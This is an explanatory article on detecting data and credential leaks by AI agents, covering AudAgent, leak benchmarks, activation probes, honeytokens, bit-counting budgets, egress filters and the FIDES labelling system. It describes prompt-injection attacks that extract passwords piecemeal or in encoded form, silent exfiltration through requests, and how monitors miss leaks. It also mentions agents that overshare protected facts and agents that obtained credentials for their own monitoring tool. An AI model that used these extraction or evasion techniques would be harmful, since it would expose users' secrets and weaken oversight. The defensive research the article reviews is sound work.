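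AudAgent's built-in rule on Social Security numbers is also too broad for many users. An agent that helps with tax returns, for example, could hardly work under it. Zheng and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that US federal law bars third parties from disclosing or even processing these numbers, citing the Privacy Act of 1974. But that act mainly governs federal agencies, and employers and banks routinely and lawfully process Social Security numbers.

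The accuracy tests measured only how well AudAgent recognised types of personal data.

| Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts from Promptfoo, a set of tests for language models | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 100 samples from Presidio's research data | 0.64 | 0.52 |

For an agent handling 100 items of personal data, these figures imply 25 to 48 misses and about 12 to 29 false detections. Zheng and colleagues prove that the comparison step accepts exactly the data uses that the translated policy permits, but only if AudAgent has detected and labelled the data correctly. An item that Presidio misses never reaches the comparison, so a transmission can look compliant even if the policy forbids sending that item. The tests also don't show how often AudAgent would wrongly flag or block a permitted task, which is the false alarm rate a user would notice.

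AudAgent adds little delay while the agent runs. On the search for Bob, it added 0.51 seconds to the Claude agent's 3.91 seconds, 0.23 to GPT-4o's 2.00 and 0.12 to Gemini's 1.91. It also takes about 3.7 seconds to start. The DeepSeek agent has no result because it could not reach the search tool.

### What the translated policy leaves out

AudAgent would not reliably distinguish the clinic's two emails. It records the tool that receives the data, so if the assistant sent both emails through Gmail, both records would list Gmail as the recipient. A privacy policy that allows disclosure to "service providers" also allows disclosure to most tools, because most tools fall under that term. The records also have no field for the person the data is about, so AudAgent cannot distinguish Ms Shah's diagnosis from her brother's.

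The test of relevance is also weak. AudAgent treats data as relevant if it appears again later in the task, for example in a tool call. In the payroll example, if the assistant attached the whole file to its email, every salary in the file would count as relevant because it was sent. The test can detect data that the agent collected and never used, but not data that it disclosed unnecessarily.

In a worked example with OpenAI's privacy policy, the translation also cut the number of data types from 29 to 17 and reduced six purposes to two labels, "relevant" and "irrelevant". Zheng and colleagues say that most of the missing data types, such as prompts and uploaded files, are not sensitive in themselves, although either could contain a diagnosis. The translation dropped the 30-day limit for temporary chats as well. Even with that limit, AudAgent could measure only how long data keeps reappearing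 in the agent's traffic, because it cannot inspect what a company stores on its servers.

Voting can catch entries that a single model misses. When Zheng and colleagues ran Gemini alone on Anthropic's policy four times, it found an average of 7.25 of the ten entries that the four models had agreed on. But a vote can discard a correct minority reading. Only DeepSeek found the category of temporary chat data, in the retention section of OpenAI's policy, so the three-vote threshold removed it. The paper does not compare the results with a lawyer's translation, so agreement among the models is its only measure of accuracy.

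More precise policies would make translation easier. According to RIT, the researchers want companies to replace broad terms such as "personal information" with specific descriptions of how they collect, process and share data. This would help AudAgent check whether a company keeps its promises, but the company would still decide what to promise. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that clearer policies do not fix a system based on notice and consent, because people cannot understand everything relevant at the moment they agree. She wanted rules for each setting that limit what websites may collect and whom they may share it with.

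Users can write their own rules for AudAgent in ordinary language, and these can be stricter than the policy. But users have to foresee the problem, and a rule can easily be too broad. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that raises a warning when a name, a location and an IP address appear together. It raised one when a user gave his name and said he was originally from Liverpool. The IP address was 192.168.0.1, which doesn't identify anyone because many home networks use it.

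### How often agents disclose too much

A more direct approach is to list, for each task, which facts should not reach which recipients. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 936 tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Earlier benchmarks were often cruder. For example, according to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), AgentDAM counted any use of the sensitive data as a leak, whoever received it.

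In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent has to read emails and documents that also contain the candidate's background check, which the manager should not receive. An agent using GPT-6 Astra included it in the update.

For each task, a language model listed protected facts, along with each fact's subject, its type and the people who must not receive it. The model then judged each fact from the viewpoints of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. Guo and colleagues kept a fact only if the model judged its disclosure inappropriate from all three viewpoints, which removed many debatable cases. They also checked each list against the text of a privacy law or regulation, and made sure the agent could complete the task without the protected facts.

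The agents did not receive these lists. After each run, another language model used the list to check whether a protected fact had reached a prohibited recipient. The table shows five of the 12 agents tested.

| Framework and model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
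| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Guo and colleagues worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something, so these leak rates do not reflect everyday use. The comparisons between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so an operator has to test the whole agent and not just its model.

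Leak rates also varied widely by type of information. On average, agents leaked 84.7% of the protected personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details, but 29.4% of the Social Security numbers and 17.1% of the credit card details. This is a problem for auditors built on tools like Presidio, which work best on the fixed-format data that agents already protect comparatively well.

Stricter agents may also be less useful. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of agents in office work, found that agents tended to leak more when they conveyed more of the information the task needed, with a correlation of 0.40. An operator who measures only leaks could choose an agent that leaves out information the recipient needs.

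### The privacy cost of inspection

An auditor has to read the permitted messages to find the forbidden ones. If one message in 1,000 is a violation, the auditor also reads the other 999, including every proper email about a patient. Inspection itself passes personal information to a new recipient, and patients who expect their neurologist to read a referral may not expect the clinic's IT department to read it too.

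AudAgent limits this drawback by analysing the traffic on the user's own computer. Zheng and colleagues require that the user controls this analysis and that it sends nothing to third parties. Outside models do translate the company's policy, but that policy is public. Language models also translate the user's own rules, which may contain private information. If Bob's friend typed Bob's address into a rule and an outside service translated it, that service would receive the address the rule was meant to protect.

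Local analysis also limits accuracy, because the large models that far outperformed Presidio in the REDACT benchmark run on outside servers. The clinic could run a capable model on its own machines, but that would cost more.

Logging the inspections creates a further risk, because a log that contains the flagged text is a second copy of the most sensitive data, collected in one place. Attackers may target it, just as OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that monitored them. The auditor could record only the type of data, the recipient, the time and the verdict, but then nobody could reread the message to check whether an alarm was false. Keeping the text for a few days and restricting who may open it would be a reasonable compromise.

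### Who remains responsible

If the assistant emails Ms Shah's employer, the clinic is still responsible. *Data protection and privacy risks*, guidance on AI agents from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), states that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. An agent is not a legal entity, and its autonomy does not change this, even when it uses data in a way that nobody at the organisation planned.

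The ICO expects some organisations to need a separate monitoring system, possibly another agent, that reads the logs and intervenes when necessary. But it is unsure whether organisations will be able to effectively monitor a growing number of agents. It also warns that personal assistants that gather information from many services increase the risk of surveillance and data breaches, and a monitor that reads all of an assistant's traffic creates much the same risk.

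AudAgent lets individual users do the checking, which is useful if they do not trust a company to check itself. The ICO considers it unrealistic to make users solely responsible for such controls, because most people lack the knowledge to maintain them. It expects suppliers to put good governance in place before they sell a system.

UK law also requires organisations to limit the personal data they process to what they need for their purpose. The ICO says they should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. The clinic could therefore give its assistant only the referral letter and a list of approved medical recipients. The assistant would then be unable to write to the employer, even if a detector missed the diagnosis.

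## Leaked credentials: planted secrets and leakage counted over a conversation

A clinic can keep a file away from an agent that doesn't need it, but agents often need passwords and access keys to do their work. These credentials may be in the model's context (the text it reads before each reply) alongside emails and web pages from strangers. Instructions in one of those emails could get the model to reveal a password, an attack called prompt injection.

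Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested three detectors for such leaks. One reads the model's activations before any text appears, another looks for fake credentials planted in the context, and a third keeps a running estimate of how much the agent has revealed. They assumed the attacker may know about these defences but not which credentials are fake or where the thresholds are. The attacker may also ask for a secret in encoded form or a little at a time, which would defeat a simple pattern rule.

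### Reading activations before the reply

Chauhan and Revankar apply the activation probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal states) at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed all of it. They do this because a language model's activations at any word depend only on that word and the text before it. If a password comes before a malicious request, the activations at the password are the same whether or not the request follows.

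They used roughly the last quarter of the model's layers and measured how far each layer's activations were from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts:

distance = √( Σ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / (σⱼ² + λ) )

Here zⱼ is one activation, μⱼ and σⱼ² are its mean and variance on the harmless prompts, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero. A small neural network combines the distances from all these layers into one score.

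On new prompts to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false positive rate of 1.5%. Searching the output for the exact credential gave an AUROC of 0.73, and the best text detector reached 0.90. The probe also performed better on encodings that were not in its training data.

These results come from favourable conditions. The experimenters knew where the credentials were, and they compared attacks with ordinary prompts, so the probe could have scored well by recognising requests for credentials, whether or not the model would comply. Its F1 of 0.990 means it caught at least 98% of the attacks in this test. In a later test on attacks from four public benchmarks, it caught 88% at the same false positive rate.

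*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* sets a harder test, in which one agent presses another for a secret for up to 20 rounds. It compares calls that leak the secret with calls under the same pressure that do not. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, a probe on another Qwen model caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%), but only 24% of its flags were real leaks. Detection was also less reliable before the leak, with an AUROC in development tests of 0.96 for the call that leaked but 0.75 for the call before it.

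That experiment also included a simple classifier that counted words in the latest message. After training on the same labelled calls, it had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.98 for the probe. Most of the probe's advantage over an untrained monitor therefore came from the labelled examples, which makes the simple classifier useful for operators who cannot read a model's activations.

Neither result shows that a probe can tell whether a disclosure is allowed. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures when the model had just read the secret, whether or not the operator had permitted them. Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *MIRAGE* with a probe for covertly encoded data. It flagged none of the harmless encoding tasks on one Qwen model, 18.8% on a Mistral model and all of them on Microsoft's Phi-3.5.

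### Planting fake credentials

A honeytoken is a fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so its appearance or use suggests a leak. The idea predates AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes early examples, including fake accounts, fake database records and "honeywords", which are decoy password hashes that trigger an alert if a thief cracks one and tries to log in with it.

A honeytoken can raise an alarm in two ways. A detector can search the agent's output for it, which may stop the reply before anyone receives it, or an outside service can report when someone tries to use it. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* explains how the free service Canarytokens supplies a fake key for Amazon's cloud platform AWS and alerts the owner when someone tries to use it. Such an alert works even if the key left in encoded form, as long as the thief decodes and uses it, but it comes only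 after the leak.

Chauhan and Revankar search the output for planted fake credentials. To make the fakes convincing, they count how often each character follows another in real credentials of the same format, add random noise to the counts, and generate new strings from them. The noise limits how much any one real credential can influence the generator. It doesn't guarantee that attackers can't spot the fakes, so they also compare the fakes with real credentials on several statistical tests, but they report no scores.

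If the model can see m real credentials and k fake ones, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is:

detection probability = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

The fraction is the chance that the attacker takes a fake, and β is the share of leaked fakes that the detector misses. With seven fakes, three real credentials and a miss rate of 1%, the probability of an alarm is 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693. Each additional fake raises this probability by less, and reaching 90% would take 30 fakes. However, an attacker who took two of the original ten credentials would set off the alarm about 93% of the time, and one who copied the whole list would almost certainly set it off.

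The formula fails when something identifies the real credential, such as a variable name that shows which password opens the payroll database. The attacker can then ignore the fakes, however many there are, and the chance of detection falls to almost zero. Chauhan and Revankar treat such clues as a deployment error and keep them out of the text the model reads. This may be difficult, because configuration files normally show what each password is for.

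Accidental leaks don't fit the formula either. An agent that sends an entire configuration file to an outside service will also send any honeytoken in it. But an agent that pastes the password it has just used into a bug report will leak a real credential without triggering a honeytoken alert.

The measured results were much lower than 69%. Searching the output for honeytokens caught 30% of single-turn attacks, although the detector recognised 99% of honeytokens that leaked individually. One likely reason is that many attacks encoded the credential, revealed only part of it or leaked something else.

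### Conformal calibration

Unlike a search for exact copies, a detector that also recognises altered copies needs a threshold for how close a match must be to count. Chauhan and Revankar set this threshold by conformal calibration, a method that uses past data to limit the error rate on new data.

The operator runs the detector on n harmless outputs and ranks their scores from lowest to highest. To keep the false positive rate within a target α, it sets the threshold at the score ranked (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 999 outputs and a target of 1%, this is the 990th score. A new harmless output is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and only the top ten are above the threshold, so the chance of a false flag is at most 1%.

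This argument holds however the detector works, provided the old and new outputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, future harmless outputs have to resemble the calibration set.

The calibration set also needs at least 99 harmless outputs for a 1% target. With fewer, the method can only set a threshold that never flags anything. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that when an operator instead calibrates on violations to limit misses, the detector has to block everything if there are too few examples.

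Even with enough data, the 1% false-alarm rate is an average over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. An operator who wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the target needs more data. The formula in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* requires at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α) independent harmless cases, where α is the target rate. That is 59 cases for a 5% target and 299 for 1%. The rate can also vary between kinds of output, so a detector could stay within 1% overall and still flag a tenth of all harmless configuration files. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that a guarantee for each kind of input is impossible in general.

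In Chauhan and Revankar's small test, calibration raised coverage (the share of cases within the calibrated limit) from 98.4% to 99.8%, against a target of 99%. Precision and recall were both 100% with and without calibration, so its main benefit was removing the need to choose the threshold by hand.

The guarantee can fail when the agent or its work changes. If an operator connects its agent to a code repository full of random-looking test keys, harmless outputs may start to resemble honeytokens. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists other causes, including hand-picked calibration examples and updates to the agent, and recommends recalibrating regularly.

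Such failures can be large. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated a method on one set of network traffic and applied it to another. The method should have returned a short list of possible labels that included the right one at least 90% of the time. That rate fell to zero, even for two models whose top choice was still right 77% to 78% of the time. Nearly all the lists were empty, which an operator could have noticed without knowing the right labels.

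Calibrating a detector on harmless outputs also does not limit how many leaks it misses. An attacker who finds a new way to disguise a credential can lower recall without changing the false positive rate the operator set.

### Honeytokens in later tests with agents

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) measured what honeytokens add to ordinary security. The target was a mock records service with a debugging page that exposed a real access key. A small open-weight model attacked three versions of the service, 20 times each.

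| Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker identified and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a honeytoken | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key was enough to prevent the theft. The honeytoken let the service identify the attacker and block it from everything else.

The placement of the decoys mattered too. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real key exposed and put decoys elsewhere on the service. Another small model ignored the decoys, found the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi ran only one session for each arrangement of decoys, but the result makes sense, since an attacker with a working key has little reason to explore.

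A honeytoken can also catch a legitimate agent. Ghifiardi gave one such agent the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page, chose to use the fake key it found there, and lost access. This weakens the usual assumption that only intruders touch decoys. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which plants fake tools instead of fake keys, claims 100% precision because no harmless request should lead an agent to call them. But Ghifiardi's legitimate agent had no need for the fake key either, and it still used it. A temporary block, like the 15-minute one in Ghifiardi's experiment, reduces the harm from a false alarm.

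Ghifiardi's models had only 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters. The security company Tracebit tested more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in an imitation of a company's cloud account. Tracebit's decoys raised an alert in every case, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). Tracebit sells these decoys, so independent tests would be more convincing. Some attackers may learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise honeypots (decoy systems), and *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* warns that researchers have catalogued recognisable features of the tokens that Canarytokens hosts.

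The largest test examined what happens to secrets after they reach an AI provider. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore and colleagues at the security company Dragos sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing fake credentials and unique web addresses. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret went to one provider in one request, so any later use could be traced to that request.

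The team found signs of compromise at three or more companies that host AI models. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The production passwords that the coding assistant repeatedly sent to its provider would have been exposed to the same risk.

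The experiment detected only secrets that somebody used, so it probably undercounted the copying. The web addresses are weaker evidence of theft than the keys, because automated programs often open any link they find. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* also cautions that the results do not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

### Counting leaked bits

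An attacker might avoid detection by asking for one character of a password in each turn. Every reply looks harmless, but together they reveal the password. Chauhan and Revankar therefore estimate how many bits of information each reply reveals and add up the estimates. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

For each reply, a trained model compares the real secret with 16 alternatives and estimates which of the 17 the reply came from. If it gives the real secret a probability p, the reply scores:

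leakage in bits = log₂(17 × p)

A reply that reveals nothing should leave the real secret no more likely than the others, so p is 1/17 and the score is 0. If p rises to one half, the score is about 3.09 bits. The highest possible score is log₂(17), or about 4.09 bits, when p is 1.

The system blocks a reply when the running total reaches a budget, which was 10 bits in the main test. Each turn can add at most 4.09 bits, so at that budget the system can't block anything before the third turn. A random 20-character key made of letters and digits contains about 119 bits, but an agent that revealed the whole key in one reply would still add at most 4.09 bits. The other two detectors have to catch leaks of that kind.

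The test used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a small part of a secret.

| Detector | Conversations detected | Typical turn of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact secret | 0% | none |
| Search for honeytokens | 6% | not given |
| Llama Guard, one turn at a time | 12% | 18 |
| Running count, 10-bit budget | 90% | 9 |

The difference is large, although the 90% comes from 50 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. Llama Guard is a weak comparison because Meta built it to recognise unsafe content, not fragments of passwords. A language model that read the whole conversation would be a better comparison.

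Chauhan and Revankar report no false blocks, but every conversation in the set contained an attack, and they do not describe any harmless conversations of similar length. That omission matters because small errors add up over a conversation. If harmless replies scored an average of 0.2 bits, the system would block an ordinary conversation after 50 turns.

The attacks it missed came early in conversations that ended before the count reached the budget. This may be common. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested groups of agents over 20 turns and found that 62.2% of the protected values that leaked were first leaked in the first three turns, with no sign of a steady build-up. Those conversations were scripted and did not include an attacker who extracted a password character by character. A running count may still be useful against that attack, but it would do less against more ordinary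 leaks.

An attacker can also start a new session, which resets the count to zero. The operator could keep the count across sessions, but then the budget eventually runs out for legitimate users too. *PlanTwin* (2026), which limits what an agent may reveal to a cloud model about each file or other object, kept its budgets running through 58 tasks. The budgets ran out in all ten areas of work it tested, and the system excluded eight objects. The quality of the agent's plans fell by only 0.8%, so an agent can still plan well under a lasting budget.

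The running count is not a guarantee even within one session, because the method estimates a lower bound on the information revealed, so the true amount may be higher than 10 bits when the system intervenes. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) uses a budget with a formal limit. At a budget of about 5.8 bits, its bound for a secret code with a million possible values was 0.34. At about 23 bits, the bound guaranteed nothing, because the code contains only about 20 bits. The median answer used about 14 bits, so a budget strict enough to protect the code would restrict many useful answers.

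### The combined system and tool calls

Chauhan and Revankar also combined their detectors and acted when any of them raised an alarm. They tested the combination on single-turn attacks from public benchmarks and on 1,000 harmless prompts.

| System | Attacks detected | False positive rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for honeytokens | 30% | 0.0% | 2 ms |
| Combined system without the probe | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
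| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full combined system | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The probe accounts for most of the result. Adding the other detectors raised recall by six percentage points and false positives by 0.3 points. Chauhan and Revankar do not explain how the system reached 71% without the probe. The search for honeytokens caught only 30% by itself, and the running count cannot reach a 10-bit budget in one turn.

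If a million calls a day included 100 leaks, the full system would raise 94 true alarms and about 18,000 false ones. An operator could therefore use the alarms to choose which calls to check further, but not to halt the agent whenever one is raised.

Operators would also have trouble reproducing the test conditions. They know where they placed their own credentials, but not where an agent will come across others, such as passwords in a configuration file. Most customers of closed models can't use the probe, which leaves them with the system that caught 71%.

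The prototype's most serious gap is that it does not check the arguments of tool calls. The payroll assistant's email to the agency is a tool call, and its text is an argument, so a password in that email would bypass the check on the agent's replies. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the honeytoken search and the running count to these arguments before each call runs. The agent's replies would still need checking, because in the development tests for *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, 44% of one model's leaks were in ordinary replies.

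## Outbound transmissions: network filters and the FIDES labelling system

The payroll assistant's email passes through several programs on its way to the staffing agency, and the operator can inspect it at each one. These checks can also catch transmissions the assistant never mentions to the manager.

### Four places to inspect outgoing data

The tool gateway is the program that receives the agent's tool calls and carries them out. When the agent sends an email, the gateway has the recipient and the full text before any encryption, and it can record which task the call belongs to. But if the agent writes a script and runs it, the gateway receives only the command that starts the script, which can then open its own connections.

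A web proxy is a server that relays an organisation's web traffic, including traffic from scripts. For an encrypted connection, it can normally record the website's name and the amount of data transferred, but not the content.

Most connections begin with a name lookup, in which a program asks a name server for the numerical address of a website. A log of these lookups shows which sites each machine tried to reach, and the operator can refuse to answer lookups for unapproved names. Refusing doesn't stop a program that already has the numerical address. A program can also send out a little data in the lookup itself, because the name it asks about may travel to a server outside the organisation.

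A firewall at the network boundary filters all outgoing traffic, whichever program sent it. It is the hardest of these checks to avoid, but it records little more than addresses, times and sizes.

### Lists of approved destinations

The simplest filter allows connections only to a list of approved destinations. The payroll assistant needs only the payroll system and the mail server, so its list would be short. The mail server needs its own list of approved recipients, because it would otherwise deliver messages to anyone. An agent that compares suppliers on the open web might need thousands of sites, and the filter would block legitimate work whenever one was missing from the list.

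An agent's answer can look clean while its requests send data to an outsider. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found in *Silent Egress* that this happened in 95% of the successful attacks on their test agent. Operators therefore can't rely on the answer to reveal a leak and have to check the network traffic.

Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, also compared several defences, with 30 runs for each.

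| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 66.7% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 100% |
| Instruction and markers | 56.7% |
| List of approved domains | 0% |
| Keyword filter on requests | 0% |

The instruction and the markers work only if the model follows them, whereas a separate program enforces the list of domains. But the experimenters chose an attacker's address clearly outside the list, so the list was almost certain to block it. They also used one small model and put the secret directly in its context, so the 100% in the first row is not a typical rate.

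The keyword filter is harder to judge because it flagged requests in only 23% of its runs, yet no data leaked in the other runs either. A filter that acts on finished requests should not change how often the model tries to send data, so something else probably differed between the runs.

The study reports no false positives in 120 runs with harmless pages, but it counted only requests to the attacker's server, which the agent had no reason to contact in those runs. The figure therefore does not show how often any of these filters would block legitimate requests.

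### Content checks and volume alarms

A network filter can check each outgoing request against the pattern rules and fingerprints used in DLP software. If it examines requests one at a time, it can miss a document sent in several pieces. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests across a session and limiting how many an agent may send.

A volume alarm adds up the bytes each agent sends, regardless of content. Suppose an agent sends an average of 25 MB a day, with a standard deviation of 5 MB. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 40 MB. It would catch an agent that uploaded a large customer database but miss a 40-byte access key, which is a millionth of the threshold. Even if each key were sent in a separate request with 1,000 bytes of addressing information, an agent that sent nothing else could send about 38,000 keys before reaching 40 MB. A 200 KB payroll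 file would also pass on most days.

A lower threshold would not solve this. If daily totals follow a bell curve, an alarm set at 26 MB would go off on about 42% of ordinary days and still miss the key. Volume alarms can catch bulk copying, but the destination is a better clue when the secret is small. An agent with a routine job rarely contacts a new site, so the operator could review each first contact, however little data it carries.

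### Encryption and shared services

Encryption hides the content of a request from the proxy and the firewall. The operator can install the proxy's certificate on every machine, so that programs accept the proxy in place of the website. The proxy then decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again. Some programs reject the substitute certificate, and the operator must exempt or block them. The proxy also gains access to every password and private message that passes through it.

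The proxy removes only the connection's own encryption. If a program encrypts a file before sending it, the file still looks like random bytes to the proxy. The operator could block all such files, but that would also block compressed archives and encrypted backups, which look much the same.

A list of approved destinations can also miss leaks through shared services, because it usually approves a whole domain, and a code-hosting or storage service may use one domain for all its customers. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack on coding assistants in which an outsider posts a request in a company's public code repository for information from a private one. An agent with access to both could copy the private information into a public reply. Both repositories are on GitHub, so all the agent's connections go to the same approved domain.

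To catch this, a filter needs information about where the data came from and who can read it at its destination, and network traffic rarely contains either.

### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that uses information-flow labels to record where data came from and who may read it. A conventional program stores and checks the labels, so injected text cannot make it allow exceptions.

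Each piece of data has two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with it.

When the agent derives something from several sources, FIDES combines their labels. Only people who may read every source may read the result:

readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

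If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The summary is trusted only if both documents are trusted.

FIDES gives a language model's output the combined label of everything in the model's context, because it has no reliable way to determine which parts influenced the output. This can make a label stricter than necessary, but it also means that a paraphrase or translation, which a fingerprint would miss, keeps the restrictions of the original.

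Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. The integrity rule permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it results from trusted data. The confidentiality rule permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

### The payroll email

Suppose the payroll file has a label that allows only HR staff and the finance manager to read it. The assistant reads the file, opens the agency's last email to find the address, and drafts its message.

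| Data | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Payroll file | HR staff, manager | Trusted |
| Agency's last email | Manager, agency | Untrusted |
| Assistant's draft | Manager | Untrusted |

Only the manager is permitted to read all the sources. The agency is therefore not a permitted reader of the draft, and the confidentiality check fails whether the draft contains the whole file or just the total.

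A message that fails a check may still be sent, because operators can combine the two rules in different ways. Costa and colleagues tested a permissive and a restrictive policy.

| Decision to send based on | Recipient may read the data | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data | Yes | Sends | Sends |
| Trusted data | No | Sends | Blocks |
| Untrusted data | Yes | Sends, unless the message has an untrusted link | Blocks |
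| Untrusted data | No | Blocks | Blocks |

Both policies would block the draft above. But if the manager had typed the agency's address into the request, the assistant would not have needed to open the agency's email and would have read only trusted data. The permissive policy would then allow the message, on the assumption that a decision free of outside influence reflects what the user wants.

This assumption is reasonable for the total, which the manager asked the assistant to send. But if the assistant attached the whole file by mistake, the permissive policy would allow that too. The restrictive policy would block both the file and the total, so someone would have to approve the total. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used the permissive policy for email and the restrictive one only for adding people to calendar events.

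### Hidden values and narrow questions

If combining labels can only make them stricter, they soon get in the way of useful work. A single untrusted email in the context makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

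FIDES limits this by keeping some data out of the model's context. When a tool returns a value with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the value and gives the model only a name for it. The model can use that name in a later tool call, and FIDES inserts the real value, with its original label, when the call runs. This lets an assistant forward three emails to a colleague without reading them, so instructions inside them cannot affect what it does next.

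If the user wants a summary of the emails, FIDES passes them to a second language model that has no tools, a design that Willison proposed in 2023. FIDES stores the summary as another hidden value, with the same labels as its sources. An injected instruction could still spoil the summary, but it could not make the second model send anything.

Sometimes the agent's next step depends on a hidden value. For example, the manager might want the assistant to send the total only if the agency has not disputed last month's bill. The assistant can ask the second model whether the agency's email disputes the bill, restrict the answer to yes or no, and read only that answer. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, which is too little to carry an address or a command, so the operator may let the assistant act on it even though the email is untrusted. A choice from n options reveals at most log₂(n)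 bits, or three bits for eight categories.

This limit applies to each answer separately. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the operator also needs to limit the number of questions, perhaps with a running count of bits like the one for leaked credentials. A single yes-or-no answer can also be very sensitive, such as whether Ms Shah has epilepsy. And an instruction in the agency's email could still make the second model give the wrong answer, and the assistant would then send the total despite a dispute.

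The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested lacked the mechanism that forces answers into a fixed format. It also hid values only when they were untrusted, not when they were confidential. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well the one-bit limit works in practice.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding values alone reduced this to 21, compared with 20 for a defence that removes tools the task doesn't need. When FIDES also applied its policy checks, no attack succeeded. A simpler agent with labels and policy checks but no hidden values also stopped every attack, so the policy checks provide the security. Hiding values mainly lets the agent complete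 more tasks under those checks.

The count of zero successful attacks depends partly on how the researchers counted. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and excluded them, for example because AgentDojo had counted a call that the policy then blocked. They also excluded attacks that only change the wording of an answer, such as a false travel recommendation, because they did not design FIDES to prevent these.

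The labels matter more. AgentDojo does not supply any, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This guaranteed that the labels covered every attack in the test, whereas an operator has to label data without knowing where attacks will come from.

With the protection, agents completed considerably fewer tasks. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, without attacks. The averages weight each environment equally.

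| Environment | No protection | Labels and checks, nothing hidden | FIDES without checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 79.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84.0% | 44.4% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

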